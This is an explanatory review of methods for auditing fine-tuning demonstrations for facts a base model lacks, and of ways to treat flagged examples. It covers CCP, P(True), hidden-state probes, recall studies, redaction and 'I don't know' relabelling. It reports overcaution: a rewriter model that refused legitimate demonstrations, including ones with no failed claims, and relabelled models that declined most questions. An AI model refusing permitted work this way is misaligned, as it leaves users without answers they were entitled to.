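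$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{entail}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{entail or contradict}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})},$$

where $x_j^k$ is the $k$-th alternative and $x_{<j}$ is the text before it. Function words such as "the" get a score of 1. The score for a claim $C$ is

$$\text{CCP}_{\text{claim}}(C) = 1 - \prod_{j \in C}\text{CCP}(x_j).$$

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the next word after "The Velmar Bridge opened in": 20% to 1931, 17.5% to 1932, 12.5% to 1933, 30% to "spring" and 20% to "stages". The plain probability of the correct year, 1931, is 20%. CCP excludes "spring" and "stages" because they don't contradict 1931, which gives 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. This matches the 40% that the model in the earlier examples gave to 1931 when asked for the year directly. If every other word in the claim scores 1, the claim's score is 0.6.

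Both the word-level and claim-level scores are called CCP, but a high score therefore means confidence for a word and uncertainty for a claim. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the claim-level convention and mark claims with high scores as uncertain. Becker and colleagues describe the same method in reverse, treating CCP as a likelihood and a claim as known if its CCP exceeds a threshold. Either description works on its own, but an auditor who took the score from one paper and the cut-off rule from the other would remove the claims the model was surest of and keep the rest.

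The product in the formula also penalises long claims. If every content word scores 0.95, a claim with five such words gets an uncertainty of 0.23 and one with fifteen gets 0.54. Fadeeva and colleagues tried a length-normalised product, the minimum and the average, but all three did slightly worse than the plain product in their test on biographies.

### Scoring someone else's sentences

Fadeeva's team designed CCP to check text that a model had just written. They criticised earlier work for judging one model's text by another model's probabilities, since the second model might have written something different. Auditing a demonstration also applies the base model's probabilities to text it didn't write, because the target response comes from a human or a stronger model. This mismatch is partly intended, since the auditor wants to know whether the base model could have supplied the fact, but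 it also creates errors that wouldn't arise with the model's own text.

One such error occurs when the target word is not among the ten most likely alternatives, perhaps because of an unusual spelling or an awkward sentence. Fadeeva's team adds the target word to the list. If the auditor doesn't, and the list contains no synonym either, the numerator is zero. If the list also contains a rival fact, the whole claim gets the maximum uncertainty of 1, however well the model knows the rest of it.

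The opposite error comes from the text before the claim. The model predicts each word of the target response from all the earlier words, which may include facts it didn't know. If the response gives the Velmar Bridge's opening year as 1931 in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the model can copy the year and will seem confident the second time. Becker and colleagues criticise CCP for this kind of sensitivity to phrasing and position. Recall Rewrite avoids the problem by asking about each claim separately.

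CCP takes much less compute than either exam because the base model needs to read each response only once. In Fadeeva's tests, it added 3% to 8% to the time needed to generate the text and calculate the simplest score, not counting the time spent splitting the text into claims. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NLI models in methods of this kind can take longer than generating the text itself. But a developer would need to run the audit only once per base model, so the extra time matters less than it would in a live chatbot.

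### A quarter of the claims

Wu's team used CCP in a training method called UNIT, which adds notes about uncertain claims to the ends of target responses. GPT-4o first splits the responses to information-seeking prompts into claims. UNIT then scores every claim in the dataset and marks a claim as uncertain if

$$\text{CCP}_{\text{claim}}(C) > \tau, \qquad \tau = \text{the 75th percentile of all the scores}.$$

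This cut-off always marks about a quarter of the claims, whether the dataset contains schoolbook facts or obscure medical details, and whether the base model is weak or strong. The method can therefore rank the claims in a dataset, but it can't measure how much of the dataset the model doesn't know. The share that Recall Rewrite finds unknown, by contrast, depends on the model's answers. To compare two base models, a developer would need a fixed threshold, preferably one checked against questions put directly to each model.

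How well any threshold can work depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Fadeeva's team measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 0.5. On English biographies of famous people, CCP reached 0.66 for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, 0.71 for Jais 13B and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. The labels for these figures came from FActScore, which makes mistakes. On 100 claims labelled by people, CCP reached 0.78 and FActScore 0.72, though chance could have affected these results considerably in so small a sample.

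In more recent tests covering 16 models and four languages, Dentan and colleagues also found that CCP still had the best overall performance among comparable methods. But when they flagged just the most suspicious claims, enough to catch at most a fifth of the false ones, only 69% of the flagged claims were false on average. Their own method, which replaces the NLI model with counts of which words appear next to each other on Wikipedia, reached 78% on the same measure and ran at least eight times as fast.

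Wu and colleagues give the least encouraging figure. They took claims written by their fine-tuned models and searched for the CCP threshold that best separated true claims from false ones. They measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: the share of false claims that the threshold flags and the share of true claims that it leaves alone. Random flagging gives 50%. The best result in any setting was about 62%, even though the search could use the test claims themselves. (The appendix prints the formula for this measure with true and false claims swapped, which would reward flagging the wrong ones, but the definition in the main text is the sensible one.)

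Suppose the threshold correctly classifies 62% of false claims and 62% of true ones, and 25 of 100 claims are false. It would flag 15 or 16 of the false claims and 28 or 29 of the true ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be mistakes.

This result measures how well CCP separates true claims from false ones, but an audit needs to find claims the model doesn't know. If a model is confident in a false claim or unsure of a true one, CCP should reflect that, yet Wu's test counts it as an error. The 62% therefore shows that CCP is a poor substitute for fact-checking, but not how well it separates known claims from unknown ones. Neither Wu's team nor Fadeeva's compared CCP with repeated questioning on the same training claims. Becker's published claims and answers would make that comparison fairly easy, at least for Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 7B.

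### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True) is a simpler score. The auditor shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model gives to "True". Saurav Kadavath and others introduced the method in 2022 to check a model's own answers. Gekhman and colleagues instead applied it to the correct answers in their dataset, to test whether PaLM 2-S would label them true.

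They then compared P(True) with SliCK. For every possible threshold, they labelled facts with a lower P(True) as unknown. They measured how many of those questions the model answered correctly after fine-tuning, as they had when checking SliCK's labels. When both methods labelled a similar share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of the P(True) unknowns correctly, which means that facts the model could supply had been labelled unknown. SliCK did better even with fewer than ten prompts per question.

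The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and its design favours SliCK. In both SliCK and the final test, the model must produce an answer in the exact wording, whereas in P(True) it judges one. The true-or-false prompt also had no worked examples, and a base model may handle that format badly, just as it may fail to match answers to letters in a multiple-choice exam. SliCK's advantage is still relevant to an SFT audit, which is about what the model can write. P(True) also did poorly in Fadeeva's results, scoring between 0.53 and 0.61 on the English biographies and trailing CCP except on one measure for GPT-3.5. It came close to CCP in Chinese, with 0.63 against 0.64, so its performance may depend a good deal on the model.

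A model may also tend to accept or reject every answer it is shown. An auditor could check for this by testing several plausible answers to the same question. If the model gives 1931 a P(True) of 0.8 but gives 1932 and 1933 the same score, the 0.8 doesn't show whether the model has learned when the bridge opened.

### Classifiers on hidden states

The remaining approach looks for signs of knowledge in the hidden states themselves. Researchers collect examples with known labels, record a hidden state $h$ for each, and train a small classifier, which in its simplest form is

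$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Once trained, the classifier needs only one pass of the base model for each new text, and nobody has to write questions for it.

*D-Score* (2026) cites earlier work, including *INSIDE*, as evidence that hidden states contain useful signals about whether a statement is true. Its own method calculates a score from the pattern of hidden states in a single pass, without a classifier or repeated sampling. This research mostly aims to detect hallucinations in a model's own output, so an auditor can't assume that such a detector will work on target responses, which the base model didn't write. Si and colleagues chose an NLI model for their match score for this reason, arguing that the base model's internal states cannot represent someone else's text well.

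The labels also determine what a classifier learns. A classifier trained on whether statements are true will learn to predict truth as best it can, but may misclassify popular misconceptions. If the labels instead record whether the model answered correctly in repeated trials, the classifier will learn to predict the result of a test like SliCK. Kadavath's team trained a predictor of this second kind on the share of sampled answers that were correct. An auditor could do the same with a few thousand questions from the dataset, use the classifier for the rest, and check a random sample of its predictions by questioning the model directly. This would take less compute than sampling answers to every question, but the classifier would reproduce the errors in the sampled labels, including lucky guesses and missed paraphrases.

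*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a review of uncertainty measures, notes that most methods based on probability distributions need the model's token probabilities, while others use only sampled text or a substitute model. An auditor usually has the base model's weights and can use any of these methods, so the choice depends more on what each signal misses than on access.

| Signal | What it measures | What it needs | What it misses |
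|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score (NOVA, EigenScore) | How similar the model's own responses are | About ten responses and their hidden states | Consistent wrong answers; prompts with many good answers |
| Match score (NOVA) | How many responses mean the same as the target | About ten responses and an NLI model | Single unknown claims in long responses; known facts that the responses leave out |
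| CCP | Whether the model was torn between rival facts at each word | Token probabilities, a claim splitter and an NLI model | Facts copied from earlier in the response; known facts in unusual wording |
| P(True) | Whether the model accepts a proposed answer | One short prompt per claim | Facts the model can state but rejects when shown them |
| Classifier on hidden states | Whatever its training labels record | Hidden states and labelled examples | Text unlike its training examples; errors in the labels |

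## Facts a model holds but fails to recall

A base model may have stored a fact in pre-training and still fail to state it when asked. Every probe described so far counts a fact as missing if the model does not produce it or scores it poorly, so an audit would flag such a fact even though the model had learned it.

### Ranked first but never written

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be some method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in the right order:

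$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)].$$

The researchers calculated this with three scores based on output probabilities (the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True)) and with a linear classifier that reads hidden states. If the classifier ranks answers better than all three output scores, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

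They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four types of question, and the classifier did best in all 12 combinations. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score (14% higher for Llama and 57% for Gemma). For 7.2% of questions, the model wrote no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

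When asked about the Volvo B58 bus, for example, Gemma gave a 76% probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, and almost none to "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but with a score of only 0.465. An auditor who accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would still have flagged the fact, so this kind of classifier needs rival answers to compare.

The team used only one wording per question, and the model might have recalled some of the hidden facts with another wording. The classifier can also miss facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that internal signals of truth weaken as a statement looks less like pre-training text, so the classifier may be less reliable on facts that a demonstration puts in unusual words.

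### With the passage and without it

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses only models' responses to distinguish facts they have stored from facts they can recall, so the 13 models it tested could include closed ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the passage preceding the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction (for example, where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

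Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct answers to a question among eight samples, leaving out any that the grader could not mark right or wrong. With $E_f$ as the two storage tests for fact $f$ and $Q_f$ as the four recall questions, the definitions are

$$\text{stored: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{recallable: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. Even when they reasoned before answering, they failed on 11–12%.

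Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all of the other four. Suppose a model passed each of the six tests 90% of the time, independently. It would appear to store $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and recall $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even if the passage had made no difference. The storage test is still informative, because in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly, compared with 5–20% of those that were not stored.

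Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models had apparently stored the link even when they failed to recall it in reverse. An auditor should therefore ask for a fact in the same direction the finished model will need to recall it.

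Rare facts were the most likely to be stored but not recalled. For the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Audits also tend to flag rare details, so for a model of this size many flags could be mistaken. But small models lack more of the facts. Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, and most published audits use models between those sizes.

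### What reasoning brings out

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on and off, so that the weights, and any facts in them, stayed the same. They used two sets of 1,000 short factual questions and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, for $k$ up to 100. They treated a fact as within the model's reach if it appeared in any of those answers. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3 on the harder set, SimpleQA-Verified.

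Few of these questions need step-by-step reasoning, so the team looked for other reasons why reasoning helps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Using the sentence once helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to aid recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

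The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer, put the rest of the list in the prompt and switched reasoning off. The model still answered correctly.

But the model can also make up the intermediate facts it reasons from. On the easier set, 71.1% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question.

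Later training can also change what a model recalls. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models did not reason as well as they could on recall questions unless prompted to think step by step, and that reinforcement learning could improve their recall. A finding about what the base model can recall may therefore be out of date by the time the finished model is released.

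### Wrong answers to known questions

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took six answers to each question from each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They counted a fact as known to a model if all six answers were right and as missing if none were. They then asked the questions about known facts again with small changes to the prompt.

When told to be truthful, models gave wrong answers to about 4–5% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 8–12% of those in Natural Questions, another trivia set. Llama, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors. With other everyday prompts, between 9% and 43% of such errors were made with high confidence, depending on the model,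 the question set and the measure. Confidence in a wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right one.

### Matching the test to the finished model

None of these studies audited training data, and most of the models had already learned to follow instructions, so the gap in a base model may differ. Still, the studies suggest that an auditor should first ask how the finished model will answer.

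If a model will be used without reasoning before it answers, it won't be able to recall a fact that emerges only after reasoning, and a strict recall test correctly marks that fact as unavailable. Removing the fact from the dataset may still be a mistake, because training on it could make it easier to recall. In the experiment on medical codes, Llama learned codes about four times as fast if it had already produced them occasionally. But PaLM 2-S lost accuracy after long training on facts it produced only rarely. Both experiments sorted facts by how often the model produced them, so they don't show what happens with a fact that is firmly stored but never produced.

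If the finished model will reason before answering, the auditor should let the base model do so too, by prompting it with worked examples of reasoning. Some facts will then pass the test because the model inferred or guessed them, and the auditor should check the reasoning for false statements. Running the test with and without reasoning would divide the claims into those the model recalls directly, those it recalls only with reasoning, and those it never recalls.

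Context raises a similar problem, because Recall Rewrite tests each claim in isolation, whereas a model writing a long answer can draw on its own earlier sentences. An auditor could cut off the target response just before a claim and let the base model continue, much as in the storage test with Wikipedia passages. This would overestimate what the model can recall if the earlier sentences contained facts it could not have supplied itself.

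### Mistakes that the target and the model share

A recall test can also make the opposite error and pass a false claim. A common myth in a target response, such as the claim that lie detectors reliably reveal dishonesty, will pass if the base model has learned it too, like the false claim about the Velmar Bridge's length. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a base model's knowledge may include false beliefs, and Recall Rewrite uses no outside evidence that could expose them.

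*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that the pre-training objective rewards because people often write them. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on its multiple-choice test. More recent models seem to have improved, at least on psychology, where *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found them less likely than people to accept such myths. This helps an audit remove myths written by human annotators, because the model's answers contradict them. The audit still misses errors that the model shares with whoever wrote the target, and these are probably more common when another language model trained on similar text wrote it.

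Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as relying on a learned association if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. One example is the statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that pre-training text often mentions alongside him.

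About 16% of Llama's errors involved such an association, and these were most common for well-known subjects. The model's hidden states during these errors looked much like those during correct answers. Detectors scored 0.48–0.69 at distinguishing these errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.86–0.93 for errors without such an association. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it got wrong, it declined 82% of those where the error had no such association but only 33% of those where it did.

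This seems to conflict with the Volvo example, where a strong association with BMW did not mislead a classifier. That classifier had learned from right and wrong answers to each question, and the model could answer most of the questions. It also had to rank competing answers, which may be easier than judging one answer alone. Even so, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth classifiers probably capture a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief, so catching a shared misconception still requires a fact check.

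### Checking a probe without an answer key

Researchers can't compare a probe's verdicts directly with what a model knows, because the weights contain no list of facts. The model may not have retained everything in its training text, and its answers show only what it could retrieve under one set of conditions. Researchers therefore use indirect checks.

One is to see how the model behaves after an intervention. The fine-tuning check on SliCK's labels was of this kind, but it could not expose stored facts that the model fails to retrieve. Simhi and colleagues instead changed the hidden states directly. They took the average state for correct answers, $F$, and for wrong answers, $H$, and shifted each new state $E$ to

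$$E' = E + \alpha(F - H),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. This supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of those on supposedly missing ones. The difference supports the labels as a whole but cannot confirm any single one.

Auditors can also check whether different probes agree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* compared six methods and found that two of them, asking the model for a confidence score and adding a "none of the above" option, agreed on 7% of questions in one dataset when applied to Mistral 7B. Agreement that low mostly means that one method accepts nearly everything and the other rejects nearly everything. High agreement can also mislead, because two probes that each flagged a random 5% of claims would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$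 of them. Auditors should set both probes to flag the same share of claims and compare their agreement with the level expected by chance.

The most direct check uses facts that the model cannot know, such as invented ones or events after its training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about events after the release of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They dropped any question that a model had ever answered correctly in open-ended form. The 32-billion-parameter version still chose the right option out of four about 44% of the time. The exam in Knowledge Consistent Alignment's code requires two correct answers out of three. At a 44% success rate, the model would pass such an exam on about 41% of topics it could know nothing about.

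Such facts measure a probe's false-positive rate $f$, the share of missing facts that it calls known. To estimate how much of a dataset the model really holds, an auditor also needs the sensitivity $s$, the share of stored facts that the probe detects. If the model holds a share $\pi$ of the claims, the probe will report

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

Recall Rewrite classified 79.4% of the tested claims as known to Qwen3 4B. If $f$, the rate at which unknown claims are classified as known, were 5%, the true share of known claims would be 78% with perfect sensitivity and 93% with a sensitivity of 85%. The same answers could therefore mean that 22% of the claims are unknown to the model, or only 7%.

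Measuring $s$ requires facts that the model certainly holds. An auditor could use facts that appear many times in a public training corpus, but those are the easiest to recall. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chose the right option for 86.5% of questions about very common subjects and 53.6% of questions about subjects named only once, though some of the rare facts may never have been stored. Sensitivity measured on common facts would therefore probably be too high for rare ones, and the audit would overstate how much the model doesn't know.

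## What can be done with a flagged example

Every audit flags some facts that the model already knows. The last calculation assumed that Recall Rewrite detects 85% of the facts a model holds and wrongly accepts 5% of those it lacks. If those rates are right, about two thirds of the claims it removed from Open Assistant were facts that Qwen3 4B already knew. A developer choosing a treatment should therefore consider what it does to examples flagged by mistake.

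Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the Velmar Bridge with the target response that it crosses the River Ost and opened in 1931. The base model's knowledge covers the river but not the year. The developer could drop the demonstration, cut the year, replace the response with "I don't know", add a note that the year is uncertain, supply the year in the prompt, or have the base model write its own response.

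### Dropping the example

Dropping a flagged example is the simplest treatment, since nobody has to rewrite anything and the other examples stay unchanged. It is also the most wasteful. Qwen3 4B knew seven of the eight factual claims that the audit tested in the response about dark matter, but dropping the response would remove all eight because the model didn't know one number.

Wan and colleagues dropped every demonstration for which the base model had failed the background exam, and trained on the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether the trained models' answers conflicted with the facts. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, the share of Llama-2 7B's answers containing a hallucination fell from 63.8% to 54.3%. GPT-4's rating of their helpfulness hardly changed (6.93 and 6.92 out of 10).

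This was the best result of many. The team tested four models on four sets of questions, and dropping examples lowered the hallucination rate in all 16 cases, but the median fall was only about 2 points. For Llama-2 13B on TruthfulQA, the rate fell by half a point. The tests also lacked a control that dropped the same number of examples at random, so part of the improvement may come from having a smaller dataset.

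NOVA's results show why such a control matters. Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the 5% of Alpaca that NOVA ranked highest, about 2,600 of 52,000 examples. The model's FActScore on biographies was 50.3, compared with 42.4 when it was trained on the full dataset, and it never declined to answer in either case. But three other methods of choosing 5% of the data, none designed to match what the model knows, produced scores of 47.9 to 48.2. By this comparison, about 70% of the improvement did not depend on selecting for familiarity.

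A second experiment suggests the opposite. It removed parts of NOVA to see what each contributed, using a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

| Training examples | FActScore on biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by quality and familiarity (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |
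| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |

Here familiarity accounts for most of the gain, but its exact share depends on the comparison, because the three rival methods scored 46.7 to 47.2 on this dataset, better than NOVA's quality score alone. Familiarity adds somewhere between 3 and 7 of the 8.6 points.

The last row also shows a drawback of selecting by familiarity alone. Si's team attribute the low MT-Bench score to ignoring other qualities of the data, such as the complexity of the instructions. NOVA's most familiar example was the request for the opposite of "assured", and a model trained mainly on prompts like that has few harder examples to learn from. Keeping only 5% of a dataset is much more drastic than dropping the flagged part, but a milder filter using the same score would have the same bias.

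### Cutting the unknown claims

Recall Rewrite keeps the demonstration and removes only the claims that fail its test. Becker and colleagues use GPT-5 mini for this, instructed to act as a redaction editor. The model receives the question, the original response, and lists of all the claims and of those to remove. It must make the smallest edits that leave no statement, paraphrase or hint of the removed claims, and it may not add new information. If too little remains to answer the question, it returns the fixed sentence "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

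For the dark matter response, the rewriter deleted the sentence with the 85% figure and kept the definition before it. Other edits have to change more of the response because later sentences depend on the removed fact. One demonstration answered the tongue-twister about how much wood a woodchuck could chuck by saying that groundhogs eat up to a pound of vegetation a day, so the answer must be a pound of wood. Qwen3 4B contradicted the figure in all ten of its answers, so the rewriter changed both quantities to "a modest amount". The new response is consistent and the model can support it, but it no longer gives the user a number.

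Most edits are light, and the median rewritten response keeps 97% of its original length, but some edits remove too much. When a user typed a line from Haddaway's song "What Is Love", the original response asked whether the user wanted to know more about that song. The rewriter removed the title, the singer and the year, leaving a question about "the song" that didn't identify it. In the response describing ChatGPT, the rewriter deleted a sentence about what the system can do, although every claim in it had passed the audit.

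Deleting a rejected claim is straightforward in prose but may be impossible in code, where many of the claims describe rules that the program follows without stating them. For example, after the audit rejected the rule that the branches of a `match` expression in Rust must agree in type, the rewriter replaced the `match` expression with a chain of `if` and `else` branches. The new program does the same thing, but it still relies on the rule, because the branches of an `if` expression must also agree in type.

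The rewriter also refused too readily. It returned the fixed refusal for 302 of the 3,467 demonstrations. In 114 of those, the audit had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, including seven where it had removed none. One of the seven was the question about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. Code made up 31% of the refusals but only 14% of the other responses. The rewriter refused a request for a Python program to generate Tribonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous three) because one of the 16 claims, about whether the index starts at zero, had failed. Becker's team suggest forbidding refusals when no claim has failed, which would fix the seven but not the Tribonacci program. A developer could also keep the original response whenever it contains code.

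To cut claims, Wu and colleagues instead give GPT-4o the prompt and a list of the claims that the base model seems sure of, and ask it to join those claims into a fluent response. GPT-4o doesn't see the original response. This avoids leftover references to deleted sentences, but it also loses the original writer's tone and organisation, which are a large part of what SFT is supposed to teach.

In Becker's tests on Qwen3 4B, evidence supported 36.0% of the claims in biographies written by a model trained on the untreated data. This share was 45.1% with Wu's cuts and 56.2% with Recall Rewrite, though the Recall Rewrite model also declined about half of the requests. The 302 refusals in its training data account for much of the difference. When the team kept only 100 of them, with the same cuts in all the other responses, the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%.

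### Answering "I don't know"

The next treatment replaces the target in every flagged example with a refusal. The new target for the Velmar Bridge example would be "I don't know", which omits the river as well as the year.

Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half known and half unknown to the model, replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know", and trained with early stopping. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

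These percentages have different denominators. As shares of all the questions, the results are:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The model therefore gave about five fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. That is a good trade-off for most uses, but less impressive than a rise from 43.0% to 61.8% suggests.

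Wan and colleagues applied the same idea to general instructions, replacing each flagged response with a sentence saying that the model didn't know the facts required. In most of their tests, this reduced hallucination rates more than dropping the flagged examples did. For Llama-2 7B on TruthfulQA, the rate fell from 63.8% to 49.2%, but the second figure excludes the 36.2% of questions that the model declined to answer. Across all questions, hallucinated answers fell by about half, to 31%, and answers free of hallucination fell from 36% to 32%. Helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, fell from 6.93 to 4.95.

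There is some evidence that the models declined the right questions. Wan's team found that ordinary fine-tuned models had hallucinated considerably more on the prompts that the new models declined than on the other prompts.

Pythia 7B lacked much of the knowledge in its training set, so about 30% of its demonstrations now ended in the same refusal. After training, it declined 94.7% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its reported hallucination rate fell from 85.1% to 60.0%, but the 60.0% is based on about five answers. Its helpfulness rating was 1.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

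Declining most of these questions was reasonable, since only 14.9% of Pythia's earlier answers were free of hallucinations. But the new model attempted only 5.3% of the questions, so it must have declined at least 64% of those Pythia had previously answered without hallucinating. It also declined 62.4% of the prompts in a set of general instructions, many of which had no single factual answer.

Relabelling an example with "I don't know" is the riskiest treatment when the flag is mistaken. If Qwen3 4B knows the fact, dropping the example only loses some training data, but relabelling it trains the model to decline a question it could have answered. Many mistaken flags would push the model towards declining familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, as Kang's randomly assigned "I don't know" answers did. A developer who wants refusals in the training data should probably reserve them for facts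 that the model never produces under any prompt, and leave doubtful examples unchanged.

### Adding a note of doubt

A developer can also keep the answer and teach the model to say which parts are doubtful. R-Tuning, a 2023 method for questions with short answers, was an early version of this approach. As Wan and colleagues describe it, the developer first checks whether the model can answer each training question, then adds a sentence to the correct answer saying how certain the model is. In a long response with only a few doubtful claims, one such sentence would not show which claims they are.

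UNIT, Wu's method, instead appends a section that lists the uncertain claims. In the Velmar Bridge example, the new target response would follow the description with a reflection heading, a sentence introducing the facts that the model is unsure of, and the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. If a response contains more than ten uncertain claims, UNIT replaces the list with a statement that the model is not confident about most of the information, because a long list would overwhelm the reader. If there are none, it adds a statement of confidence in the whole response.

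Wu and colleagues add these notes only for prompts that seek information. In training, those prompts tell the model to list uncertain claims at the end, while other prompts tell it to answer directly. The model therefore learns to write notes on request, so a developer has to include the same instruction to get them from the finished model.

The main answers stayed about as truthful and helpful as those of ordinary fine-tuned models, with no statistically significant difference across the experiments, so any benefit has to come from the notes themselves. This similarity is expected because the training still includes every unknown claim in its original confident wording. If learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones, as Kaplan's experiments suggest, adding a note at the end doesn't prevent that.

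So far the notes are not very informative. Their balanced accuracy at separating false claims from true ones ranged from 50.5% to 54.7%, where random flagging gets 50%. Since the margin over 50% is half the gap between the shares of false and true claims listed, the model listed false claims about 1 to 9 percentage points more often than true ones.

The model did learn something from the notes. Its choices matched the CCP labels with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 72%, except when the training data consisted only of LIMA, a small set of carefully written demonstrations, few of which seek information. The main weakness is that CCP itself is poor at separating true claims from false ones, so a model that reproduced its labels perfectly would still write poor warnings. A developer could keep UNIT's format and choose the uncertain claims by questioning the base model, as Recall Rewrite does, though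 none of these studies tested that combination.

A mistaken flag does less harm here than with most other treatments, because the fact stays in the response and the user just sees an unnecessary warning. But the harm grows as warnings accumulate. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that users may end up checking more facts themselves, and with notes this inaccurate, much of that checking would be wasted.

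### Putting the facts in the prompt

Changing the prompt can also resolve the mismatch. Wan's team added the reference passage that GPT-3.5 had written for each failed exam to the prompt and left the target response unchanged. In the Velmar Bridge example, the prompt would include a short passage on the bridge's history, and the model could copy the opening year, 1931, from it. Becker's formal condition excludes facts already stated in the prompt, so the example would no longer require knowledge the model lacks.

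This works only if the passage contains the facts the response needs. If GPT-3.5 described the river and the region but left out the year, the model would still have to make up the year, and the prompt would also contain a page of irrelevant text. An auditor who has already split the response into claims could avoid this by putting the unknown claims in the prompt.

The results were good for three of the four models. On TruthfulQA, where the finished models received no passages, the hallucination rate fell from 63.8% to 59.0% for Llama-2 7B and from 50.5% to 46.8% for Llama-2 13B. Helpfulness ratings stayed within 0.2 points of the originals. Mistral 7B also improved on all four sets of questions.

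The treatment raised Pythia's hallucination rate on three of the four sets, including from 58.0% to 65.5% on one set of 300 general prompts. Wan and colleagues suggest that the model came to depend on the passages attached to about 30% of its training examples and performed poorly without them.

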